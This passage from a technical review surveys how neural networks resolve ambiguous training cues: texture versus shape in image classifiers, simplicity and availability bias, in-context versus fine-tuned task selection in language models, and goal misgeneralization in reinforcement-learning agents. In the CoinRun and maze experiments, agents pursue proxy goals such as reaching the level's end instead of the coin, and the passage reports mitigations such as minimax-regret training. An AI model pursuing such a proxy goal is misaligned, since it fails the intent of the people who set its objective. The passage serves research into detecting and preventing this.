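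The comparison between 80% and 28% is less informative than it looks, because the alterations were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, the bilateral filter left 52% of the original texture, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A filter that left only 18% of the texture might have lowered accuracy much further. The researchers acknowledge that their methods reduce a cue without eliminating it, and that shuffling adds artificial edges that might disturb a network for reasons other than the loss of shape. The photographs were also mostly the ones that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, so each may have offered several clear cues.

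Part of the disagreement is about how the papers define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. A network that recognises small pieces of objects but is largely insensitive to how they fit together could be called "texture-biased" in the 2018 paper and reliant on "local shape" in the 2025 one.

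With the change of method, the standard ResNet-50 still needed texture more than people did. Weakening texture reduced people's accuracy by about 2% and the network's by about 20%. But the network was also more sensitive than people to every other alteration, so this result doesn't show that texture is its main cue.

### Texture in medical and aerial images

Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on five sets of natural photographs, five of medical images and five of aerial or satellite images. Because the sets had different numbers of classes, they put the results on a common scale:

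relative accuracy = (altered − chance) / (original − chance)

If a ten-class network's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, for example, its relative accuracy is (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 50%.

On natural photographs, shuffling reduced accuracy the most. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 24% of its accuracy after local shape was weakened and 62% after texture was. The 62% is lower than the 80% for 16 broad categories, perhaps because telling similar dog breeds apart depends more on fur. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of classes. Zebra, spider's web, guacamole and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

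Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical sets. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which were already greyscale. The networks trained on aerial images depended on texture more than the other two groups did, and many of their classes, such as farmland and residential areas, are repeating patterns. The researchers used the same architecture throughout and trained the medical and aerial networks from random weights, so the differences come mainly from the images and tasks, and a single figure for the texture bias of CNNs would hide them.

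### Recognition and preference

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) keeps the aim of comparing shape with texture but criticises both the images and the score. If style transfer separated the cues cleanly, the texture of a class should be recognisable regardless of its shape. Instead, the classes whose stylised texture networks recognised well tended to be those they also recognised from shape alone, which suggests that shape leaks into the texture. The paper also gives examples in which one cue overwhelms the other, such as an image with a keyboard's shape and an elephant's texture in which the keyboard is no longer recognisable.

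The shape-bias formula adds a further difficulty because it is a ratio. Take a network that gives the shape answer on 8% of images and the texture answer on 2%, and another that gives them on 80% and 20%:

8 / (8 + 2) = 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%

The two networks get the same score, although the first recognises almost nothing. The rotation-trained network's shape bias rose because it had become worse at recognising texture.

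The scoring also limits which labels count. If a network's top three answers are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and "rabbit" is not a permitted category, "cat" counts as its answer. When the researchers counted only a network's first choice among all labels, CNNs gave the shape label for 4% of conflict images and the texture label for 21%, on average. With restricted labels, these figures rose to 20% and 30%. The averages imply that shape bias rose from 16% to 40%, but for an ordinary ResNet-50 it rose only from just below 20% to 22%. Restricting the labels exaggerates how much networks recognise in these images, but it did not create ResNet-50's texture preference.

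The researchers built an alternative called REFINED-BIAS. It has 6,000 images made from 20 new classes, of which ten have a distinctive shape, such as an hourglass, and ten a distinctive texture, such as a strawberry. Each image contains only one cue. A shape image shows white contours on a black background, and a texture image consists of rearranged patches from inside the object. Instead of counting correct answers, they calculate a *sensitivity* for each cue:

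sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ

Here N is the number of images and rᵢ is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its labels for image i. A correct label ranked first adds 1 to the sum, one ranked second adds 0.5 and one ranked hundredth adds 0.01. A preference score is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

They also asked 66 people to classify images from REFINED-BIAS and 22 to classify cue-conflict images. *Fleiss' kappa* measures how much people agree beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

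| | Cue-conflict images | REFINED-BIAS |
|---|---|---|
| Human agreement on shape (kappa) | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Human agreement on texture (kappa) | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Human accuracy on shape | 78% | 99% |
| Human accuracy on texture | 42% | 87% |
| CNNs' first choice is the shape label | 4% | 46% |
| CNNs' first choice is the texture label | 21% | 63% |

The low human accuracy on texture matters most for the original claim, because people who can't identify the texture in a conflict image will answer with the shape if they recognise anything. Some of the gap between 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50 may therefore reflect which cue people could recognise rather than which they prefer.

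The last two rows are not a fair comparison. On a conflict image, a network's first choice can match only one of the two cues, so its shape rate is low partly because it prefers texture, which is what the test is meant to measure. REFINED-BIAS uses separate images for shape and texture, so both rates could reach 100%. Still, on about three-quarters of the conflict images, the first choice matched neither cue.

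REFINED-BIAS avoids this problem by removing the conflict, so it measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, not which one it follows when they disagree. A network could recognise both equally well and still always follow texture when they conflict. The preference score also depends on which classes supply the images. When the researchers used classes without a distinctive shape or texture, the score no longer gave the expected results.

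Their check of the benchmark is partly circular because it assumes that the training had its intended effect, which is what a benchmark of this kind should test. They used four kinds of training that they expected to encourage the use of shape. The preference score rose significantly for all four, but on the cue-conflict images it rose significantly for only one.

The evidence from *adversarial training* is more convincing. This method trains a network on images with tiny changes calculated to make it fail. A ResNet-50 trained with one of the strongest versions of this method had a shape bias of 74% on the cue-conflict images, compared with 22% for the ordinary network. But it was less sensitive to both shape and texture on REFINED-BIAS, with a shape sensitivity of 0.43 compared with the ordinary network's 0.56. Looking only at the shape bias ratio would therefore mislead a researcher into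 concluding that adversarial training had taught the network to use shape.

### What is left of the original claim

Three papers agree that the architecture of CNNs does not force them to use texture. Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2018 that texture bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data", and their retraining experiment showed that a ResNet-50 could lose it. Hermann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing the crops and colours. Burgert and colleagues set out to refute the idea that CNNs have an inherent texture bias, which is a stronger claim than the 2018 paper made.

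They disagree about how the networks behave after standard training. Good evidence shows that ImageNet-trained CNNs usually give the texture answer on these particular images. Hermann and colleagues found this with networks they had trained themselves, and it also happens when the networks choose among all 1,000 labels. There are exceptions, such as the CNN Inception V3, which scored 50% on the same images in the REFINED-BIAS study. After the shuffling experiment, there is much weaker support for the broader claim that CNNs recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture.

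The title of the 2018 paper also claims that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". The more accurate network was trained on stylised and ordinary photographs together, then further on ordinary ones. It got 76.7% on ImageNet, against 76.1% for the standard ResNet-50. But the REFINED-BIAS researchers measured its shape bias on the cue-conflict images at 22.9%, almost the same as the standard network's 22.2%, so the gain in accuracy can't have come from a higher shape bias as the paper defined it.

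Evidence on whether shape bias improves robustness is mixed. On a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, the network trained only on stylised images had by far the highest shape bias, but its error score of 77.3 was no better than the standard network's 76.7. The network trained on both stylised and ordinary images had the lowest error score, 69.3, but more varied training images, rather than shape bias, could explain this.

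Later models weaken the claim further, although six transformers trained only on ImageNet still gave the texture answer for 66% to 79% of the cue-conflict images that they classified by either cue. The REFINED-BIAS study also tested larger models trained on far more images: three versions of OpenCLIP, trained on about two billion captioned images, and three of DINOv2, trained on 142 million unlabelled images. Each had a simple classifier on top, trained on ImageNet. On the original cue-conflict images, all three DINOv2 models and one OpenCLIP model showed a statistically significant preference for shape, and the other two OpenCLIP models showed no significant preference. On REFINED-BIAS, all six significantly favoured shape. These tests give the direction of the preference but not its size, so they don't show how close the models come to people's 95.9%.

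None of these studies measures how well shape and texture each predict the labels in ImageNet, so none can separate a network's inductive bias from what it learned from its training photographs. Better conflict images would not solve this, because the uncertainty is about the training data. To attribute a preference to the network, an experimenter has to make training images in which both cues predict the label perfectly.

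## Which visual cue wins when the training images make all cues agree?

When several cues predict the label perfectly, image classifiers usually follow the one that is easiest to compute from the pixels. In the experiments below, they never followed the object's shape when colour was available. People who learn from the same kind of images mostly follow shape. The networks' rankings are not fully general, though, because making a cue larger or more conspicuous can change which one they follow.

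### Four cues in simple drawings

Scimeca and colleagues used images of a triangle, square or ellipse on a black background, which varied in shape, colour, scale and orientation. They trained a fully connected network, a small CNN (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, with ten seeds each, on a set in which all four cues agreed.

All three architectures relied mainly on colour, with scores near 100%. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% on the other cues, which is the score for an unused cue. ResNet20 also used scale, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. When the researchers left colour out of the set of cues, the networks relied on scale. On face photographs, all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though none dominated. Cue preferences varied far less across architectures here than they had on grammar, where the preferred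 rule changed with the type of recurrent unit and attention.

Scimeca and colleagues looked for the cause in the space of possible weights. Many settings of the weights give nearly zero loss on an ambiguous training set, and the researchers wanted to know how much of that region belongs to each cue. Ordinary training almost always produces a colour-based network, so to get an orientation-based one they trained on all combinations of cues, labelled by orientation. They compared the networks in three ways:

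- They changed the weights slightly in random directions and measured the loss on the ambiguous images. The loss stayed low over a wide area around colour-based networks and rose steeply around orientation-based ones.
- They shifted a network's weights by a random amount, retrained it on the ambiguous images, and checked whether it still followed the same cue. The largest shift that a cue survives measures its *basin of attraction*. Colour-based networks remained colour-based after large shifts, while the others gradually became colour-based too.
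- They connected two networks by a path of weight settings that all had zero loss on the ambiguous images. Between a colour-based and an orientation-based network, nearly the whole path followed colour.

To explain why colour takes up so much of the space, they used *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Nobody can compute it exactly, so they counted the parameters (adjustable weights) in the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn each cue with less than 1% error on its training images.

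| Cue | Order of preference | Order of basin size | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Scale | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | more than 273,000 |

Earlier theoretical work links complexity to abundance by the inequality

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here p(f) is the probability that randomly chosen weights produce the function f, K(f) is the function's complexity, and a and b are constants. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the upper bound on p(f) by the same factor. If simple rules occupy more of the weight space, training is more likely to end at one of them.

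The parameter counts match the order of preference exactly, but the evidence about the weight space fits less well. Shape has a larger basin than scale, although ResNet20 preferred scale. On the faces, the loss was steepest around gender-based networks, although gender ranked above age. The inequality sets only an upper limit, and it applies to random weights, not trained ones. None of the networks the researchers tried could learn orientation to the required accuracy, so it may have ranked last because it was too hard to learn rather than because the networks preferred other cues.

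### A digit joined to a photograph

Scimeca and colleagues' four cues differ in many ways besides complexity. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses cues whose complexity is known exactly. Each example in its main dataset is a list of 50 numbers, and every number predicts the label perfectly. The first number is between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. For each of the other 49 numbers, the classes occupy five alternating bands, so separating them takes four thresholds.

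To see which cues a network used, the researchers scrambled some of the numbers across test examples, so that those numbers no longer carried information about the label. This test detects mixed rules that a conflict-set average can hide. In the two-bit example, a network that learned "A and B" or "A or B" would get 75% accuracy whichever cue the researchers scrambled, while a network that learned only A would get 50% when they scrambled A and 100% when they scrambled B.

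Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied entirely on the first number, which was the simple cue. Scrambling the other 49 numbers, the complex cues, had no effect on their answers. In the fully connected networks that the researchers examined more closely, it also left the strength of the answers unchanged. Scrambling the first number reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. The networks could use the complex cues, because they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one. The result was the same with 249 complex cues and one simple one.

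Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks, and trained four standard CNNs to tell the two kinds of image apart. All four relied on the digit and ignored the photograph. The photograph was a slightly weaker cue in practice, since a network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% right, but the experiments with lists of numbers don't have this problem.

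They then added noise to the simple cue so that it could predict at most 95% of labels, while each complex cue (now with seven bands) still predicted every label. The data therefore favoured the complex cues and were no longer ambiguous. Fully connected networks of six sizes still relied on the simple cue and got about 95% of test examples right. Their training accuracy was at least 98%, more than the simple cue allows, so they had probably memorised some of the noisy examples. Without the simple cue, the same networks learned the complex cues perfectly.

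The researchers also proved that a network with one hidden layer ends up this way on a smaller version of the data, in which the simple cue is −1 or 1 and the complex cue is −1, 0 or 1. A short calculation shows why the simple cue gets a head start. Suppose the label y is 1 when the complex cue is −1 or 1, and −1 when it is 0. Multiply each cue by the label and take the average:

- For the simple cue, x always equals y, so x·y is always 1 and the average is 1.
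- For the complex cue, x·y is 0 for one class, and for the other it is 1 and −1 equally often, so the average is 0.

Early in training, the weights respond mainly to averages like these. According to the theorem, the weights on the simple cue soon grow to about 2/√k in a network with k hidden units, while those on the complex cue barely move from their random starting values. By then the network's test error is very small, so using the complex cue could reduce it only slightly. The theorem covers only a fixed, small number of training steps, so it doesn't rule out a much later switch like the one Murty and colleagues saw in grammar networks.

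### Predictivity and availability

Shah and colleagues' results with a noisy cue show that a cue's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, competes with its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the two independently in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*.

Each of their examples starts with a label y, which is 1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z₁ and z₂. Each hidden number comes from a bell curve centred on μ when the label is 1 and on −μ when it is −1. The cue's predictivity is the share of examples in which the sign of the number matches the label, and a μ of about 1.28 makes it 90%. The network doesn't receive the hidden numbers themselves. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

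x = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂

where w₁ and w₂ are random directions and α₁ and α₂ set how strongly each cue appears in the input. Raising α₁ makes the first cue more available without adding any information about the label.

The two cues sometimes disagree during training, so some mixture of them is the best rule. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with an optimal classifier, which finds the best straight boundary between the classes. They tested both on 900 points spread evenly over the possible values of z₁ and z₂. A classifier's *reliance* on the first cue is its agreement with that cue minus its agreement with the second, on a scale from −1 to 1. The measure of interest is then

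bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

With this subtraction, a network that follows a cue only because the data support it counts as having no bias. The ImageNet studies couldn't distinguish such a network from a biased one.

When both cues were 90% predictive, an eight-layer network relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, it did so even when that cue was less predictive. In one example, the bias was 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Networks whose units only add and scale their inputs had little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units, such as ReLUs (which replace negative values with zero), was enough to produce it.

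Hermann and colleagues also derived this result mathematically, by treating a very wide network with two layers as a simpler kind of model whose predictions they could write down. In a linear network, the predictions are equally sensitive to the availability of both cues. In a ReLU network, they are more sensitive to the first cue whenever

α₁μ₁ > α₂μ₂

If the cues are equally predictive, the network is biased towards the more available one. A cue with a predictivity of 85% (μ of about 1.04) needs to be only about 24% stronger in the input to have more influence than a cue with a predictivity of 90%. The researchers call the bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, but the derivation uses several approximations, and the two cues differ only in the ninth derivative of the measure of sensitivity. The derivation therefore shows the direction of the bias but not its size. The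 experiments provide the evidence that the bias is large.

### People learning the same categories

Any learner might be biased towards available cues. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, tested this by teaching people and CNNs the same five categories. Each image showed a figure made of small coloured patches arranged in five segments. The arrangement of the segments, which the researchers call the shape, predicted the category perfectly. So did a second cue, which was, depending on the experiment, the position and colour of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

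Each experiment had 25 participants, who saw 300 training images for one second each and were told after each answer whether it was right. The test included conflict images, in which the shape came from one category and the second cue from another, and images with only one cue. The main CNN was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 2,000 of the new images. A third learner, a Bayesian model with no prior preferences, counted which features went with which category.

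In the table, people's accuracy with each cue alone comes from a separate experiment in which shape predicted nothing. Chance is 20%.

| Second cue | People's accuracy with this cue alone | People followed | CNN mainly followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and colour of one patch | 17% | shape | the patch |
| Colour of one segment | 21% | shape | the segment |
| Average patch size | 52% | shape | patch size |
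| Colour of the whole figure | 99% | shape (12 people) or colour (13) | colour |

The Bayesian model learned both cues in every experiment, so the images contained enough information to learn both. People rarely did. With whole-figure colour, their average scores suggested that they used both cues, but only because the average combined 12 people who used shape with 13 who used colour. Averaging over seeds causes the same problem when different training runs learn opposite rules.

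The experiment in which shape predicted nothing works as a single-cue control. In it, people could not learn two of the four cues, the patch and the segment, even when the researchers told them which cue to look for and gave them three seconds per image. Their choice of shape over those cues therefore shows a limit on what they can learn, not a preference. There is better evidence that people prefer shape to patch size, which they could learn to some extent but ignored when shape was available. The CNN learned each of the four cues when it was the only one, so its choices are easier to interpret.

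In a second set of experiments, shape was present in only 80% of the training images, while the other cue still predicted every label. People continued to use shape, except when the other cue was whole-figure colour, where the number using shape fell from 12 to 7. The CNN came to rely almost exclusively on the other cue.

Malhotra and colleagues then tested a ResNet-50 that had been trained on Geirhos and colleagues' stylised photographs to favour shape. It relied more on shape when the two cues were equally predictive, but followed the other cue when it was more predictive. This happened even when the researchers froze 49 of the network's 50 layers. They concluded that shape bias has different sources in people and in CNNs. The comparison can't show whether the human bias is innate, because the participants had spent their lives among objects whose shape matters.

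### How large and how conspicuous each cue is

Colour and size both beat shape in Scimeca and colleagues' drawings and in Malhotra and colleagues' figures, whether the size was that of the object or of the patches. Nam and colleagues had also found colour easier to learn than the identity of a digit. This agreement fits the explanations based on complexity and availability, because a network can read colour from a few pixels but must combine information from many parts of an image to recognise shape.

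These results don't show that colour would beat shape for every choice of colours and shapes. Scimeca and colleagues chose their colours from white, red, green and blue, which are easy to tell apart. A network might need more than 1,200 parameters to distinguish three similar shades of green, and colour might then lose to scale, but the researchers didn't test different versions of the same cue.

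Hermann and colleagues encoded two hidden numbers as the colours of a circle and a square, so the cues differed in availability only through size. When the two cues were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle the larger it was. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle was less predictive.

They found similar effects in photographs of birds placed on backgrounds of land or water. The type of bird predicted the label in 99% of images, but the networks relied on the background far more than an optimal classifier would. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, made the networks rely more on the bird. Whether the networks rely more on the bird or the background therefore depends partly on how the photographer framed the picture.

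A small cue can win. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a white square of 4 × 4 pixels, less than 2% of the area of a 32 × 32 photograph, to each training image in a position that depended on the class. Networks classified nearly every image correctly with the square and many fewer without it. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy and CNNs the least. Suhail and Sethi interpret this as a difference in reliance on the square, but they didn't test images with the square in the wrong place, and an architecture that is worse at recognising the objects would also lose more accuracy when the square is removed.

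*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* does use conflict images, and it reports the opposite difference between the two architectures. After training on digits whose texture always matched the label, a small CNN classified 90% of conflict images by texture and 3% by digit. A small attention-based network classified 40% by texture and 48% by digit. Which cue wins can therefore depend on the architecture, at least for these very small networks.

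In another experiment from the same paper, the researchers blended a texture for each class into photographs of ten kinds of object. When texture and object always agreed in training, two CNNs trained from random weights chose the texture on every conflict image. The comparison favored texture because the objects were hard for these networks to recognize. Even after training with textures that matched the label no more often than chance, they identified the object in only 30.5% of conflict images. When those networks trained further on images where the texture was highly predictive, their rate of texture choices rose from 7% to 83% after one pass through the data and to 100% after 48. As with Malhotra and colleagues' frozen network, earlier training against a cue did little to keep the networks from using it once it became useful.

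If researchers could measure each cue's availability before training, they could predict which cue the network would use and make the cues equally available. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proposes that networks first learn the feature that accounts for the most variation in the raw data. In a version of Colored MNIST where colour matched the label 90% of the time, the difference between red and green images accounted for 25% of the variation in pixel values.

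*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) derives a measure of availability from the same kind of approximation that Hermann and colleagues used. The measure rose as the shortcut's correlation with the true label increased, so it doesn't separate availability from predictivity. On the bird photographs, it identified a shortcut that the network learned early but gave a low value to a second one that the network learned later.

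## Which task or goal does a model take from ambiguous examples?

In the experiments on sentences and images, two cues fitted the same labels. Researchers have also used this design to test which task or goal a model learns, because the examples in a prompt can fit two tasks and the rewards in a game can fit two goals. Language models often chose the more familiar task, and game-playing agents often went to where the reward had been during training, even after it had moved. Showing that an agent has learned a particular goal takes more evidence than showing that a model uses a particular cue, because an agent can end up in the wrong place for several reasons.

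### Two tasks in one prompt

Si and colleagues made ambiguous prompts from four kinds of text-labelling task. In each task, they paired the standard cue, which the original dataset's labels record, with several rival cues in turn. They tested the base version of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and a version that had also had *instruction tuning*, which is further training to follow instructions. The table gives the share of conflict cases on which each version followed the standard cue, averaged over the rivals.

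| Standard cue | Rival cues | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | film or restaurant, length, final punctuation, particular words, capitals | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | type of source, length, negation words, shared words | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| Yes or no answer to a question about a passage | question word, shared words, form of the question, passage length | 38.2% | 73.4% |
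| Toxicity of a comment | gender, sexuality, religion or race mentioned, length, capitals | 45.8% | 45.9% |

Both versions strongly preferred sentiment to most of its rivals. On the two tasks with paired texts, the base version leaned towards the rival cues and the instruction-tuned version towards the standard ones. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have included similar tasks. Results differed greatly between some pairs of cues. On film and restaurant reviews, for example, the base version followed sentiment in only 56.1% of conflict cases, compared with 92.4% for the instruction-tuned version.

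On toxicity, neither version showed a clear preference on average, perhaps because the models had trouble recognising toxicity in these comments. Even when instructed to label comments by toxicity, the instruction-tuned version did so in only 60.1% of conflict cases, compared with 90.6% when instructed to label them by the religion mentioned.

Such instructions had little effect on the base version. In the instruction-tuned version, they raised use of the standard cue by an average of 12.2 percentage points and use of the rival cue by 24.2. The effect depended heavily on the pair of cues. An instruction to separate film reviews from restaurant reviews raised the share of answers that followed it from 7.6% to 98.9%, but an instruction to go by the final punctuation mark raised that share from 0.9% to only about 15%.

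Examples sometimes had even less effect than instructions. When Si and colleagues replaced half of the 16 examples with ones in which punctuation gave the right label and sentiment the wrong one, the instruction-tuned version still followed sentiment in 98.0% of conflict cases. They suggest that a language model may use examples partly to recognise a task it already knows, not just to learn a new rule. The model might also be unable to use final punctuation as a rule, which a control with punctuation as the only cue would reveal.

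### The same examples in a prompt and in fine-tuning

A model could resolve the same ambiguity differently when fine-tuned on the examples than when given them in its prompt. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama 3 the same examples both ways in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. Each example was a pair of whole numbers below 100 labeled with a meaningless word, "Baz" or "Rud", depending on which side of a straight line the pair fell on. Many different lines are consistent with a few examples, so the model's answers on the remaining pairs show its bias.

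The prompted and fine-tuned models reached similar accuracy but made different errors. The prompted model tended to repeat a label for pairs that shared a number with an earlier example. It also favoured the diagonal line, as if the task were to say which number is larger. Its line was too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when the true line was at 60 degrees. The fine-tuned model also did best on horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines, but the diagonal affected it less.

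One of their tests was an ambiguous-cue experiment. When the examples in the prompt strictly alternated between the two classes, an example's position in the list predicted its label as well as the numbers in it did. The model then continued the alternation for every pair it was asked to label, even pairs that the prompt had already shown with the other label. Longer repeating patterns had little or no detectable effect. Si and colleagues shuffled their examples, which prevents order from becoming a third cue.

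Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used artificial languages whose rules define exactly which strings belong. They compared the probabilities that prompted and fine-tuned models gave to the same strings, which were similar when both models had partly learned a language and diverged when they had learned it better. Confavreux and colleagues, by contrast, saw the prompted model's biases most clearly after only a few examples. The two studies measured bias differently, so their results may be compatible. Neither study tested both prompting and fine-tuning on examples where two named cues always agree, so they don't show whether a model that labels reviews by sentiment when prompted would also do so after fine-tuning on those reviews.

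### Games with two goals

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning on this game and three others, then changed the levels so that the two goals no longer earned the same reward. A program generated a different layout for each level, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a few layouts.

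| Game | Goals that coincide in training | Test that separates them | What the agent usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | reach the coin, or reach the right-hand end | coin in a random place | ran to the end and ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | reach the cheese, or reach the upper right corner | cheese in a random place | went to the corner |
| Maze with a yellow line | reach something yellow, or reach a line | a yellow gem and a red line | went to the gem |
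| Keys and chests | open chests, or collect keys | twice as many keys as chests, where training had twice as many chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test when just 2% of training levels disambiguated the goal by putting the coin in a random place. Agents trained without such levels were still somewhat sensitive to the coin, since they missed it less often than an agent that could not see it and touched it only by accident. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a different paper with a similar title, reports that in a replication of the experiment, spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

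The agents' behavior was harder to correct in the maze with cheese than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region from one training run to the next. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. The two results are not directly comparable, because a CoinRun agent occasionally saw a coin far from the end, while in the maze the cheese always stayed near the corner.

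The maze with a yellow line had no correct answer, because the training reward did not specify whether colour or shape mattered. The agent chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 cases, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This preference for colour matches the results for image classifiers, but the researchers tested only one colour and one shape.

Keys and chests differs from the other games because one possible goal, collecting keys, is a means to the other, opening chests. The agent earns a reward only for opening a chest, and opening one uses up a key. In training, keys were scarce and all of them were useful, so an agent that collected every key did well. In the test, half of the keys were useless. The agent sometimes even tried to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that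 it learned to collect keys partly because keys come up more often than rewards. They also expect agents to learn goals based on simpler cues, much as extractability predicts for language models.

### Choosing levels by regret

A designer who doesn't know which unintended goal, or *proxy goal*, an agent might learn cannot easily write levels to rule it out. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, had the training procedure search for such levels. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent following the proxy goal can lose reward there.

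Ordinary training samples levels from a fixed mixture and maximises the average return, which is the total reward with later rewards counting for less. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of the levels distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one. An agent that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops when the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop at that agent. The researchers prove this in general form, but the theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, since it doesn't model the agent's inductive bias.

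Their alternative uses *regret*, the amount by which an agent falls short on a level:

regret of agent π on level θ = best possible return on θ − return of π on θ

An agent that ignores the cheese has no regret when the cheese is in the corner. If the cheese is elsewhere and the best possible return is 0.9 while the agent gets 0, its regret is 0.9. *Minimax regret* training teaches the agent to reduce its regret on levels that an adversary picks to make that regret as high as possible. If the agent can see the whole level, then getting within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret provably also puts it within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels.

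In practice, the adversary is a program that samples levels from the fixed mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores the ones with the highest estimates for training. ACCEL, a more advanced version, also makes random edits to stored levels. The researchers tried two ways of estimating regret. One subtracts the current agent's return from the best return any agent has achieved on the level during training. The other uses the exact best possible return instead, which they could compute only because their mazes are simple.

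They tested these methods on a maze with the cheese usually in the corner, a maze with the cheese usually on a dish, and a version of the game keys and chests. They scored the true goal and the proxy goal separately. In the first maze, reaching the cheese earned a true reward of 1, and reaching the corner for the first time added 1 to a proxy score that they did not use in training.

With a fixed mixture and few distinguishing levels, the agents got a low true return and a high proxy return on those levels, so they could navigate them but went to the wrong place. In the corner maze and in keys and chests, agents trained on a fixed mixture followed the true goal only when about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower rates. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all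 three games at every rate tested above zero, down to 0.001%.

Estimating regret from the agent's own past performance worked less well in keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than the fixed mixture. Chests were scarce on the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely got a high return there by chance. Its best past return on those levels was therefore too low, and the adversary underestimated the regret.

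When no training level distinguished the true goal from the proxy goal, the adversary had nothing to select. ACCEL could still prevent the agent from learning the proxy goal if its edits could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese. Regret training therefore works by finding distinguishing levels, which were rare in the original mixture. It does not make an agent choose the right goal from ambiguous levels, and it needs a reward that is correct on the levels it finds.

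### Inability, habit or another goal

An agent that misses the coin may be unable to play the altered level, repeating movements that worked in training, or pursuing another goal. Its score on the true goal is low in all three cases.

Researchers can check for inability by measuring what else the agent does. Langosco and colleagues counted how often the CoinRun agent died or got stuck, separately from how often it passed the coin and reached the end. Their slides about the work distinguish this agent from one that fails because its screen contrast has been changed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' proxy score checks for inability more directly, because an agent that cannot navigate will score low on both goals.

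The new layouts rule out a memorised sequence of key presses, since the agent would run into obstacles, but they don't rule out a general habit of moving right and jumping over whatever is in the way. This habit is harder to distinguish from a goal because it would also take a CoinRun agent to the end of most levels.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end by making that wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, which is good evidence that the wall was not its goal. The researchers describe the agent's objective as "move right", but the result fits a habit of moving right equally well, because the agent never had to move in another direction to get further right.

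The training method for these agents uses an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates expected reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was next to the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The actor had learned from the critic, yet it left the position that the critic rated highest. A researcher who inspected only the critic would therefore have wrongly predicted what the agent would do next.

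Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test, based on a framework for separating *agents*, which act to achieve some goal, from *devices*, which follow a fixed rule. Let τ be the observed path. The test compares two averages:

p(τ | agent) = Σ p(τ | goal R) × prior(R)

p(τ | device) = Σ p(τ | rule d) × prior(d)

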